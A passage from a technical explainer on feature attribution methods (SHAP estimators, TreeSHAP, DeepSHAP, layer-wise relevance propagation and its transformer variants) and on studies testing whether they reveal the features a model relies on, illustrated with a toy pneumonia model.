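Musco and Witter tested the methods on tree models for eight datasets, where they could compute the exact values. They measured the squared error divided by the squared length of the attribution vector. On the hardest dataset, with ten coalitions per feature, the mean error was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP library, and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. An error of 0.023 means that the estimates are off by about 15% of the vector's length. That may be accurate enough for ranking features, but it is a lot of noise for a training signal.

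Much of the gain over plain KernelSHAP comes from paired sampling, which accompanies each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing alone cut the error by a factor of about four or more. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing separates it from the even part.

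The paper's own estimator, OddSHAP, models only the odd part. It first fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find the important interactions between features, then includes those interactions in the regression. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the paper's eight test models. RegressionMSR, a method from 2025, also fits trees but then corrects for what the trees missed.

| | Text network, 14 tokens | Image network, 16 patches | Cancer data, 30 features | Crime data, 101 features |
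|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions used | 1,440 | 1,705 | 2,281 | 11,126 |
| Sampling orders | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

Errors are comparable only within a column. OddSHAP had the best average rank of the eleven estimators tested, but its large gains were on tree models, and RegressionMSR did slightly better on the two neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues also found that interactions among five or more features are negligible in their tree models but substantial in the networks, so an estimator that does well on trees may not do as well on neural networks.

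All of these methods choose coalitions without using the outputs so far. *ShaplEIG* (2026) maintains a statistical model of v and picks the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This needs fewer model runs, but choosing the coalitions can take hours. *ShapleyOG*, by Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), combines this approach with OddSHAP's restriction to the odd part and cuts the selection time by a factor of 233 to 1,634. Averaged over 14 test problems, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 coalitions, and in the best case it matched OddSHAP with about half as many. It saves time overall when one evaluation of v takes a tenth of a second or more, but at a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. Simpler estimators also beat ShapleyOG on a few problems with 20 features or fewer, and Rundel and colleagues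 don't know why.

Sampling still takes too much computation for ordinary training, because the values are out of date after every change of weights. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) and *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) avoid repeated sampling with networks that output Shapley values along with their predictions.

### TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP

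TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the internal structure of decision trees and sums of many trees. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and sends the input down a branch according to the result. If the feature is in the coalition, TreeSHAP follows the input's own branch. If the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. TreeSHAP computes the Shapley values of the resulting v exactly, without running through all coalitions.

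The values are exact only for the chosen v. Kumar and colleagues class this version as conditional, but the branch shares only roughly capture how the features depend on one another. Sundararajan and Najmi found its assumptions unclear, and Lundberg told them by email that the implied distribution is the one the tree generates. A feature that appears in no tree gets zero even if it is correlated with one that does. Another version, interventional TreeSHAP, uses background examples, and Fumagalli and colleagues used it to compute the exact values for their tests on tabular data.

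DeepSHAP is a method for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee built on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each unit's value on the input with its value on the reference input and passes the differences backward through the layers. In the pneumonia model, the hidden unit's input rises from −1 at the reference to 1, and its output rises half as much, from 0 to 1, so the unit passes back a multiplier of ½. Each lung sign rises by 1 and has weight 1, so its attribution is ½. The marker also gets ½, through its direct connection. For one reference input, DeepSHAP needs about two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are.

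DeepSHAP happens to match the exact values here, but it generally doesn't, because it treats each unit as a straight line between the reference and the actual input. If the hidden unit were ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) instead, its input would rise from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2. The multiplier would then be ⅔, and the lung signs would get 4/3 and 2/3, while the exact Shapley values would be 3/2 and 1/2. Both pairs add up to 2, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the error.

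### What the axioms leave open

Even with v fixed and computed exactly, the axioms may not describe a good explanation. Kumar and colleagues stress that the Shapley value is unique only because it satisfies all of the axioms together. If any axiom is dropped, other rules become possible. Additivity is the least obvious axiom. A rule that splits the total equally among all features that ever affect the output satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy, but not additivity. For the pneumonia model, it gives the same answer as the Shapley value, ½ each. But if the marker's weight were 0.1, this rule would give every feature 0.37, while the Shapley value would give the lung signs ½ each and the marker 0.1.

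Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity (in the slightly stronger form of linearity) by arguing that an attribution forces a model into a linear form, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. This seems right for an attribution penalty. The equal split would give a marker with a large influence on the output the same attribution as a lung sign with a small one, and the penalty would not reflect the difference. Kumar and colleagues object more broadly that dividing a total among players isn't what people want from an explanation, and they advise against Shapley values outside narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. This objection matters less in training, where nobody needs to read the attributions.

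Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values themselves can mislead about which features are relevant to a prediction. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value, a relevant one can have a value of zero, and both can happen for the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for functions with any number of on/off inputs, irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones.

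The mildest case needs only two binary features. Suppose a model outputs 0 if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and 1 otherwise, and we want to explain its output at (1, 1). Fixing x₁ = 1 is enough to guarantee an output of 1, and fixing x₂ = 1 is not, so x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is ¾. It rises to 1 when we fix only x₁ = 1 and falls to ½ when we fix only x₂ = 1. The Shapley values are therefore ⅜ for x₁ and −⅛ for x₂.

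Whether −⅛ is a mistake depends on what one wants to know. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* had argued three years earlier that two standards for such explanations are equally valid. Shapley values describe a feature's average effect in a neighbourhood of the input, and minimal sufficient sets describe which features are enough to determine this one prediction. In the example, x₂ is unnecessary for this prediction but changes the output when x₁ = 0. Someone who wants a model to ignore x₂ altogether would want the penalty to count that effect.

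*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the problem arises because Shapley values count coalitions that an explanation should exclude. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes a different importance measure, which respects feature relevance and builds on contrastive explanations, the minimal sets of features that must change to alter the prediction. The paper predicts that this measure will be efficient in some settings, such as decision trees. Using it in a loss for neural networks would require further adaptation, because gradient descent needs a number that varies smoothly with the weights, and a feature is either in a minimal set or not.

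A relevant feature with a Shapley value of zero is a bigger problem for training. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1, and the second lowers it by 1. Both Shapley values are therefore 0, although removing either feature would change the output from 0 to 1. A penalty on either attribution would also be zero at this input. Using all four inputs as background data gives each feature a value of −¼ instead, so the penalty would reflect the model's use of them.

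## How does layer-wise relevance propagation explain a prediction?

LRP runs the pneumonia model once, on the actual input, whereas LIME and SHAP run it on altered inputs. It works backward through the network, dividing the output among the units that produced it until it reaches the input features. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, both for neural networks and for an older kind of image classifier. According to Bassi and colleagues, computing an LRP heatmap takes about as long as computing an input gradient. LRP is therefore much faster than LIME or the sampling form of SHAP.

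### Passing the output back

Each unit j multiplies its inputs xᵢ by weights wᵢⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ, and applies a function such as ReLU to the total zⱼ. LRP starts by giving the chosen logit a relevance equal to its value and every other logit a relevance of zero. It then divides each unit's relevance Rⱼ among the unit's inputs in proportion to what each contributed to zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

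The sum runs over all units j that receive input i. Later papers call this basic rule LRP-0.

In the pneumonia model, the hidden unit contributes 1 to the output of 1.5 and the marker contributes ½, so these are their relevances. Each lung sign contributes 1 to the hidden unit and the bias contributes −1, for a total of 1. The input attributions are therefore (1, 1, ½), and the remaining −1 goes to the bias. LIME with a very narrow kernel gives the same attributions, with the −1 as its intercept.

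Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. It resembles SHAP's efficiency axiom, but LRP distributes the whole output, whereas SHAP distributes the difference from the output at a reference input. In the example, the three features' relevances add up to 2.5, and the bias's relevance of −1 brings the total to 1.5. Bach and colleagues mention the option of sharing the bias's relevance among the inputs. Splitting the −1 equally between the lung signs gives (½, ½, ½), which here happens to match the Shapley values.

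Even exact conservation is weak evidence that the attributions are right. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a method can satisfy conservation by giving every pixel an equal share of the output, or by giving all of it to the first pixel.

With more than two classes, the starting point also matters. A feature can raise the logit for pneumonia and still make pneumonia less probable if it raises the logits for other diseases more. Bassi and colleagues describe a variant that gives such a feature negative relevance by starting from ln(P/(1 − P)) instead of the logit, where P is the probability of the class.

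### The other rules

Most other LRP rules change the share of a unit's relevance that each input receives. In the table, w⁺ is the weight if positive and 0 otherwise, w⁻ is the weight if negative and 0 otherwise, and l and h are the lowest and highest values an input can take. The attributions come from applying each rule to the hidden unit and LRP-0 to the output.

| Rule | What each input counts for | Attributions | Where people use it |
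|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | xᵢwᵢⱼ | (1, 1, ½) | last layers |
| LRP-ε | xᵢwᵢⱼ, with ε added to the size of the total | (0.8, 0.8, ½) for ε = ¼ | fully connected and middle layers |
| LRP-γ | xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) | (⅔, ⅔, ½) for γ = 1 | layers closer to the input |
| z⁺ | xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ | (½, ½, ½) | hidden layers whose inputs are never negative |
| zᴮ | xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻ | (½, ½, ½) | first layer, for inputs with known bounds |

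LRP-ε uses a small number ε to keep the division stable when zⱼ is close to zero, but ε also absorbs some relevance. With ε = ¼, each lung sign gets 1/1.25 = 0.8, the bias gets −0.8, and ε absorbs the remaining 0.2. If ε is very large, almost no relevance reaches the features.

The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions. It conserves relevance in the example because it leaves out the negative bias, but it also leaves out evidence against the prediction. If the marker lowered the logit, z⁺ would give it zero relevance. A more general rule by Bach and colleagues handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0, this rule is the same as z⁺ whenever no bias is positive.

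LRP-γ lies between LRP-0 and z⁺. It gives more weight to positive contributions but still counts negative ones. If we count the bias as another input, each lung sign gets a relevance of (1 + γ)/(1 + 2γ), which is 1 at γ = 0 and approaches ½ as γ grows.

The zᴮ rule is meant for pixels, for which zero may be an arbitrary shade of grey. It measures each pixel from the lowest possible value if the weight is positive and from the highest if the weight is negative, because that value would lower the unit's total the most. In an experiment by Montavon and colleagues, pixels ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. With this range, a pixel with value 0 and weight 1 counts for 0 under LRP-0 but for 0.5 under zᴮ.

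People often combine several rules in one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, cite a 2019 overview of LRP that recommends combining LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ. The overview also advises asking users what kind of explanation they understand best. That is reasonable for a heatmap that people will read, but it gives little guidance for a training loss.

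### Input times gradient, and what ε changes

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives each feature its value multiplied by its input gradient. Bassi and colleagues prove this by dividing each relevance by the value of the corresponding input or unit, Gᵢ = Rᵢ/xᵢ. Unit j's relevance is then ReLU(zⱼ) · Gⱼ, and the LRP-0 rule becomes

Gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · [ReLU(zⱼ)/zⱼ] · Gⱼ

The fraction in brackets is 1 when zⱼ is positive and 0 when it is negative, like the derivative of ReLU, so this is the same formula that computes gradients layer by layer. At the last layer, both G and the gradient equal the weights into the logit, so they also agree in every layer below. In the pneumonia model, the input gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (1, 1, ½), and multiplying it by the inputs leaves it unchanged because they are all 1.

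LRP-0 therefore has the gradient's weaknesses. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from earlier, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so LRP-0 gives x no relevance and assigns the whole output of 1 to a bias. LRP-0 also gives zero relevance to any feature whose value is zero, which matters when a model is trained on these attributions.

LRP-ε changes only the fraction in brackets, which becomes zⱼ/(zⱼ + ε) for positive zⱼ. With ε = 0.01, a unit passes back 99% of what it receives if its output is 1, half if its output is 0.01, and 9% if its output is 0.001. Weakly active units therefore count for less, and the effect compounds over many layers. Input times gradient is noisy in deep networks, and this damping removes some of the noise. Bassi and colleagues chose LRP-ε for ISNet, their network trained on LRP heatmaps, partly for this reason.

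The same algebra led them to LRP-Flex, a short implementation of LRP-ε that uses the software that already computes gradients for training:

1. Change the backward step of every ReLU so that it multiplies by a/(a + ε), where a is the ReLU's output.
2. Run the network on the input and store the ReLU outputs.
3. Ask the software for the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the input. Because of the changed backward step, it returns G instead of the true gradient.
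4. Multiply G by the input, feature by feature.

Their earlier implementation had separate code for each architecture and ran to about 4,000 lines. LRP-Flex is about a tenth as long, and they call it "model-agnostic" because it needs no architecture-specific code. All nonlinear functions in the hidden layers must still be ReLUs. Other common layers, such as batch normalisation and pooling, need no special treatment because they can be rewritten as linear layers or merged with neighbouring ones. The heatmaps are differentiable, so a training loss can include them, but the changed backward step must be off when the software computes the ordinary gradient of the loss.

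### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules mostly by intuition. Montavon and colleagues tried to derive such rules from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line. Suppose we can find a root point x̃, an input similar to x for which the output is zero. Then

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (derivative with respect to feature i at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

and each term can serve as an attribution. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Searching for such a point is slow for a large network and may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore looks for a separate root point for each unit, which is much easier.

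The hidden unit of the pneumonia model outputs 1 at (1, 1). If we lower both lung signs together, the output reaches 0 at (½, ½). Each sign has moved by ½ and the slope is 1, so z⁺ assigns ½ to each. In general, z⁺ searches for the root point by moving the inputs with positive weights towards zero, and zᴮ moves each input towards the bound that lowers the unit's output. Both searches stay within the inputs' possible values. Montavon and colleagues proved that, for one hidden layer without positive biases, both rules conserve relevance and never produce negative values.

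They also tested the rules on a network with 400 hidden units that detects a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Deep Taylor decomposition conserved the relevance, consistent with the proofs, while searching for one root point for the whole network lost a large fraction of it. The zᴮ heatmaps aligned well with the digits. The results are encouraging for a small network, but a heatmap that outlines the right digit doesn't necessarily show how the network recognised it.

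Sixt and Landgraf doubt that the theory justifies the rules. The straight-line formula is exact for a ReLU network only if x and x̃ lie in the same linear region, a connected set of inputs that share the same gradient. LRP-0 corresponds to choosing zero as the root point for every unit. In the pneumonia model, the hidden unit's total at (0, 0) is −1, so the unit is off and its gradient is zero. A Taylor expansion at that point would assign the lung signs no relevance, whereas LRP-0 assigns them 1 each.

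The method does not ensure that root points lie in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf tested this with 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three layers of ten units. LRP-0, LRP-γ, z⁺ and the related w² rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to squared weights, all produced some root points outside the input's region. This refutes a general guarantee, but one small untrained network can't show how common the problem is in practice. It is probably worse in deeper networks, which can have many more and smaller regions.

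The paper also proves that deep Taylor decomposition is either too close to the gradient or too flexible. If the root points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the result is the gradient times (x − x̃), although the method was supposed to improve on the gradient. If the root points may vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any attribution. Shapley values follow uniquely from their axioms once v is fixed, but no comparable result exists for deep Taylor decomposition. The rules may still work well, but this has to be shown by experiments.

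### Positive-only rules and the later layers

In experiments reported in *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) had already found that z⁺ heatmaps hardly depend on a deep network's later layers, even though those layers determine which class the network predicts.

The reason is that each layer's backward step multiplies the relevances by a matrix, and the z⁺ rule's matrices have no negative entries. Suppose that every layer has two units, and that each unit passes 60% of its relevance to one unit below and 40% to the other:

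| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, it barely matters which unit had the relevance at the start. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, long products of non-negative matrices lose this dependence on the starting unit. The later layers can then change only the overall strength of the heatmap, and normalising the heatmap for display removes that change too. If the matrices have negative entries, the differences between columns can survive. With shares of 150% and −50%, for example, the difference between the two columns would double at every layer.

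The researchers tested this on a small image network and two large ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images. In one test, they compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In another test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Heatmaps from the affected methods stayed almost the same even after some convolutional layers were randomised.

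The researchers also replaced the relevance in a late layer with two different random vectors and passed both back through the network. The cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, reached at least 0.99 for every backward method tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the method behind DeepSHAP. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's results also became nearly identical in direction, which strongly supports their explanation.

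The usual response is to use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output and z⁺ or the αβ rule only in the convolutional layers. The heatmaps then depend on the class, but Sixt and colleagues consider this a partial fix. In VGG-16, the later layers could make regions of the heatmap stronger or weaker but could not change the details within a region. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the fully connected layers can adjust the heatmap only on an 8 × 8 grid. In ResNet-50, combining the rules did not solve the problem, because the late convolutional layers already mix information from the whole image.

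*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such heatmaps show which input information the network uses, not how much each input adds to the score. It also notes that these methods have helped people find shortcuts. These points are compatible because a heatmap can reveal that a network uses the metal marker without showing whether the marker raises or lowers the probability of pneumonia.

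### Same function, different attributions

LRP can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. For example, suppose we replace the hidden unit in the pneumonia model with two identical copies and give them output weights of 10 and −9. Since 10 − 9 = 1, the new network returns the same output as the old one for every input.

The z⁺ rule ignores the copy with the negative weight. At (1, 1, 1), it divides the output of 1.5 in proportion to the remaining contributions, which are 10 from the other copy and ½ from the marker. The marker's attribution falls from ½ to 1/14, and each lung sign's rises to 5/7. An explanation loss of a₃² would become 49 times smaller, although the model relies on the marker exactly as before.

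LRP-ε is sensitive to how a network's weights are scaled. Dividing the hidden unit's weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its output weight by 100 leaves the function unchanged. But this reduces the unit's total to 0.01, so with ε = ¼ each lung sign's attribution drops from 0.8 to about 0.04. LRP-0 gives the same attributions before and after this rescaling, because in ReLU networks it depends only on the input and the gradient of the function.

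### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain operations that don't fit the rules described so far. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early adaptation of LRP to transformers. It measured how much individual attention heads matter but did not trace relevance back to the input words.

An attention layer computes a weighted sum of vectors that represent the words, and the weights also depend on the words, so the layer multiplies two quantities that both come from the input. For a product a · b, input times gradient gives ab to each factor, so the total is twice the output. Treating the attention weights as constants in the backward pass restores conservation, but it assigns words no relevance for their effect on the weights. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, instead gives half of the relevance to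 each factor.

The relevance scores from the halving rule also depend on how the network is built. If a network computes a · b · c by multiplying a and b first, c gets half of the relevance and the other two get a quarter each. If it multiplies b and c first, a gets half.

Normalisation layers rescale a vector to a standard size. Suppose such a layer scales (3, 4) to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). For the first output, input times gradient assigns 0.384 to the first input and −0.384 to the second. These add up to zero instead of the output of 0.6, because doubling both inputs would not change the output. If the backward pass treats the divisor, 5, as a constant, the layer becomes linear and the first input gets the full 0.6.

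Transformers also use activation functions other than ReLU. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes an identity rule for these functions, which passes a unit's relevance through the activation function unchanged. According to the paper, early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the other main blocks, which contain these activation functions.

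As with LRP-Flex, one can compute AttnLRP efficiently as the input times a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form for forecasting models and averages the size of each input's relevance over many examples to get a global score. DynamicLRP, the more general method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), passes relevance back through the graph of elementary operations that the software records when it runs the network, so its rules apply to operations instead of whole layers. The term "model-agnostic" in the paper's title has the same meaning as it does for LRP-Flex.

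Researchers have not settled on the right rules for transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions lack attributions for word positions, which transformers encode separately from the words. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with the change in the output when one part of the input is removed. LRP can differ from this measure without being wrong. In the pneumonia model, removing one lung sign lowers the output by 1, which matches LRP-0. The z⁺ rule and the Shapley value both give the sign ½ because they divide the credit for a joint effect.

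## Do the three methods identify the features a model uses?

In the pneumonia model, LIME, SHAP and the basic LRP rule all give the marker an attribution of ½, which equals its weight. They agree because the model simply adds the marker's term to the rest. If the marker interacts with a lung sign, the methods can disagree about whether the model uses the marker at all. Consider a second model that outputs 1 if the first lung sign or the marker is present, and 0 if neither is:

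g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₃)

The table gives the attributions for both models when all features are present, with all zeros as the reference input.

| Method | Pneumonia model (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Either-or model (x₁, x₃) | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, widest kernel | (½, ½, ½) | (½, ½) | average change when the feature is switched on, over all combinations of the others |
| LIME, narrowest kernel | (1, 1, ½) | (0, 0) | drop in the output when only this feature is removed |
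| SHAP | (½, ½, ½) | (½, ½) | the feature's share of the rise from the reference output |
| LRP-0 | (1, 1, ½) | (0, 0) | the feature's value times the slope of the output |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | (½, ½, ½) | (0, 0) | the feature's share of the positive contributions passed on by active units |

In the either-or model, removing the marker alone doesn't change the output, because the lung sign is enough. The hidden unit is off, so LRP assigns the whole output to the bias. SHAP gives the marker half the credit because the marker would also be enough on its own. Each number is correct for the quantity in the last column, so whether the model "uses" the marker depends on which quantity is meant.

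### Different neighbourhoods, different attributions

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a simple formula, usually a linear one, to the model over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure the error of the fit. LIME and KernelSHAP differ only in their kernels.

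A linear formula can't match the ReLU part of the pneumonia model at all four combinations of the lung signs. The best linear fit is off by ¼ at each combination, and LIME's widest kernel produces that fit. The narrowest kernel produces a formula that is exact when at least one sign is present but off by 1 when both are absent, so neither formula is more accurate at all four combinations.

Han and colleagues generalise this in their "no-free-lunch theorem". For any explanation, there is a neighbourhood where its largest error is at least the smallest worst-case error that a formula of the same kind could achieve over all inputs. For the pneumonia model, that bound is ¼. To prove the theorem, they take the input where the explanation fits worst and construct a neighbourhood that contains it. The result is almost self-evident and doesn't show how much methods disagree on a real model, but it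 means that nobody can pick the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood.

If the model itself is linear, the bound is zero and the methods differ only in scale. For a feature with weight ½ and value 3, the input gradient is ½, while LIME and KernelSHAP give 1.5 if a value of zero means the feature is absent.

Han and colleagues exclude LRP from the eight methods because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. But one of the eight, input times gradient, is the same as LRP-0 in ReLU networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses a broader scheme that includes LRP. It traces disagreement between methods to five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path between the reference and the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the conservation rule.

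The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of which method is best. A common test alters the features that a method ranks lowest and checks that the output barely changes. Han and colleagues ran this test on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 national statistics. LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods when the test set features to zero, as those two methods do. Gradient methods did best when the test added small random noise instead. The test therefore partly measures whether it alters inputs in the same way as the method.

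### Tests with a planted feature

A fairer test uses a model known to rely on a particular feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built such models by altering the training data. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered every image with a positive label in one of five ways: blurring the edges, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or adding a watermark. A network can do much better than 50% only by using the alteration.

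The random labels matter because without them a model may be able to use features other than the intended one. In an earlier benchmark, researchers paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds and assumed that the model would use the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that data and found that it could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so the background was not a reliable correct answer for testing explanations.

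They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell in the region the alteration could affect. Ideally, this would be close to 100%. They tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP, but not LRP. No method consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random heatmap.

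The target of 100% is slightly too strict. High accuracy shows that the alteration determines the predicted class, but the exact logit can still vary with the bird, so attributions to the bird may be correct. But this can't easily explain why the scores depended so much on the type of alteration, or why they often failed to rise as a network became more accurate during training. SHAP's scores for watermarks did rise, but they were also higher for larger, more visible watermarks, which people need the least help to find. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test an explanation method on a model with a known shortcut before trusting it on a real one.

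In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of LRP and a gradient-based version of SHAP, along with two other methods. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. Networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

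The heatmaps barely distinguished these networks from the others. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps showed high attributions for the watermark even when the networks had been trained without watermarks, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector. In 2019, other researchers had used LRP to argue that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and got a similar heatmap from networks for which the watermark carried no information about the class.

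Some of those attributions may still be correct. When the networks that had never seen a watermark were tested on images where half had one, their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87, so the watermark did affect their outputs. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes whether a feature carries information about the label from whether it influences the model's output. Clark and colleagues mostly apply the first standard, but an attribution penalty depends on the second. Their result still shows that a bright watermark on a heatmap does not prove that the model learned a shortcut.

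Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the second standard to synthetic images, tables and time series. They define a component's true importance as the change in the output when they remove it, and report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested. In the either-or model, this definition gives both features an importance of zero, so SHAP's value of ½ would count as a mistake. The benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025) defines the correct attributions relative to a reference input, which suits methods that use one. Since the definition affects which methods score well, it is unsurprising that *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares methods on synthetic tables, finds no method that is best in all settings.

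### What SHAP values can't reveal about a flexible model

A method can also fail when its attributions are computed without any error. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether a user can infer from an attribution how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Complete: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference inputs. This is SHAP's efficiency axiom.
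- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose the marker's brightness b can range from 0 to 2, and that its actual value is 1 and its reference value is 0. If the model adds a function f(b) to its other terms, a complete and linear method must assign the marker f(1) − f(0). The table shows four possible choices of f.

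| Function of b | Attribution | Slope at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the larger of −b and b − 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the smaller of 2b and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 |

All four combinations of attribution and slope occur, so you can't tell from the attribution whether a small change in brightness would affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. So any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the model is sensitive to a feature does no better than guessing in the worst case. Its lowest rate of correct detections across models can't exceed its highest rate of false alarms.

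The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the reference values must lie outside the range of changes being considered. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Large ReLU networks are rich enough, but linear models aren't, and SHAP values do reveal how a linear model uses a feature. The theorem also doesn't apply to the on/off features of the pneumonia model, although Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few possible values.

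The theorem covers integrated gradients and the single-reference and interventional forms of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional form but haven't proved one. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or the input gradient, because they aren't complete. It generally doesn't cover LRP either, because LRP distributes the whole output and often assigns part of it to biases. Methods outside the theorem can still be unreliable. For example, the input gradient correctly identifies sensitivity to very small changes but can miss sensitivity to larger ones, as with the third function in the table.

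The theorem concerns the worst case, which ordinary training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. LIME and the gradient methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the researchers tested individual pixels, while a shortcut usually covers many. Still, explanations can fail on real models, and Galinkin notes that researchers have deliberately built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide a dependence on a feature.

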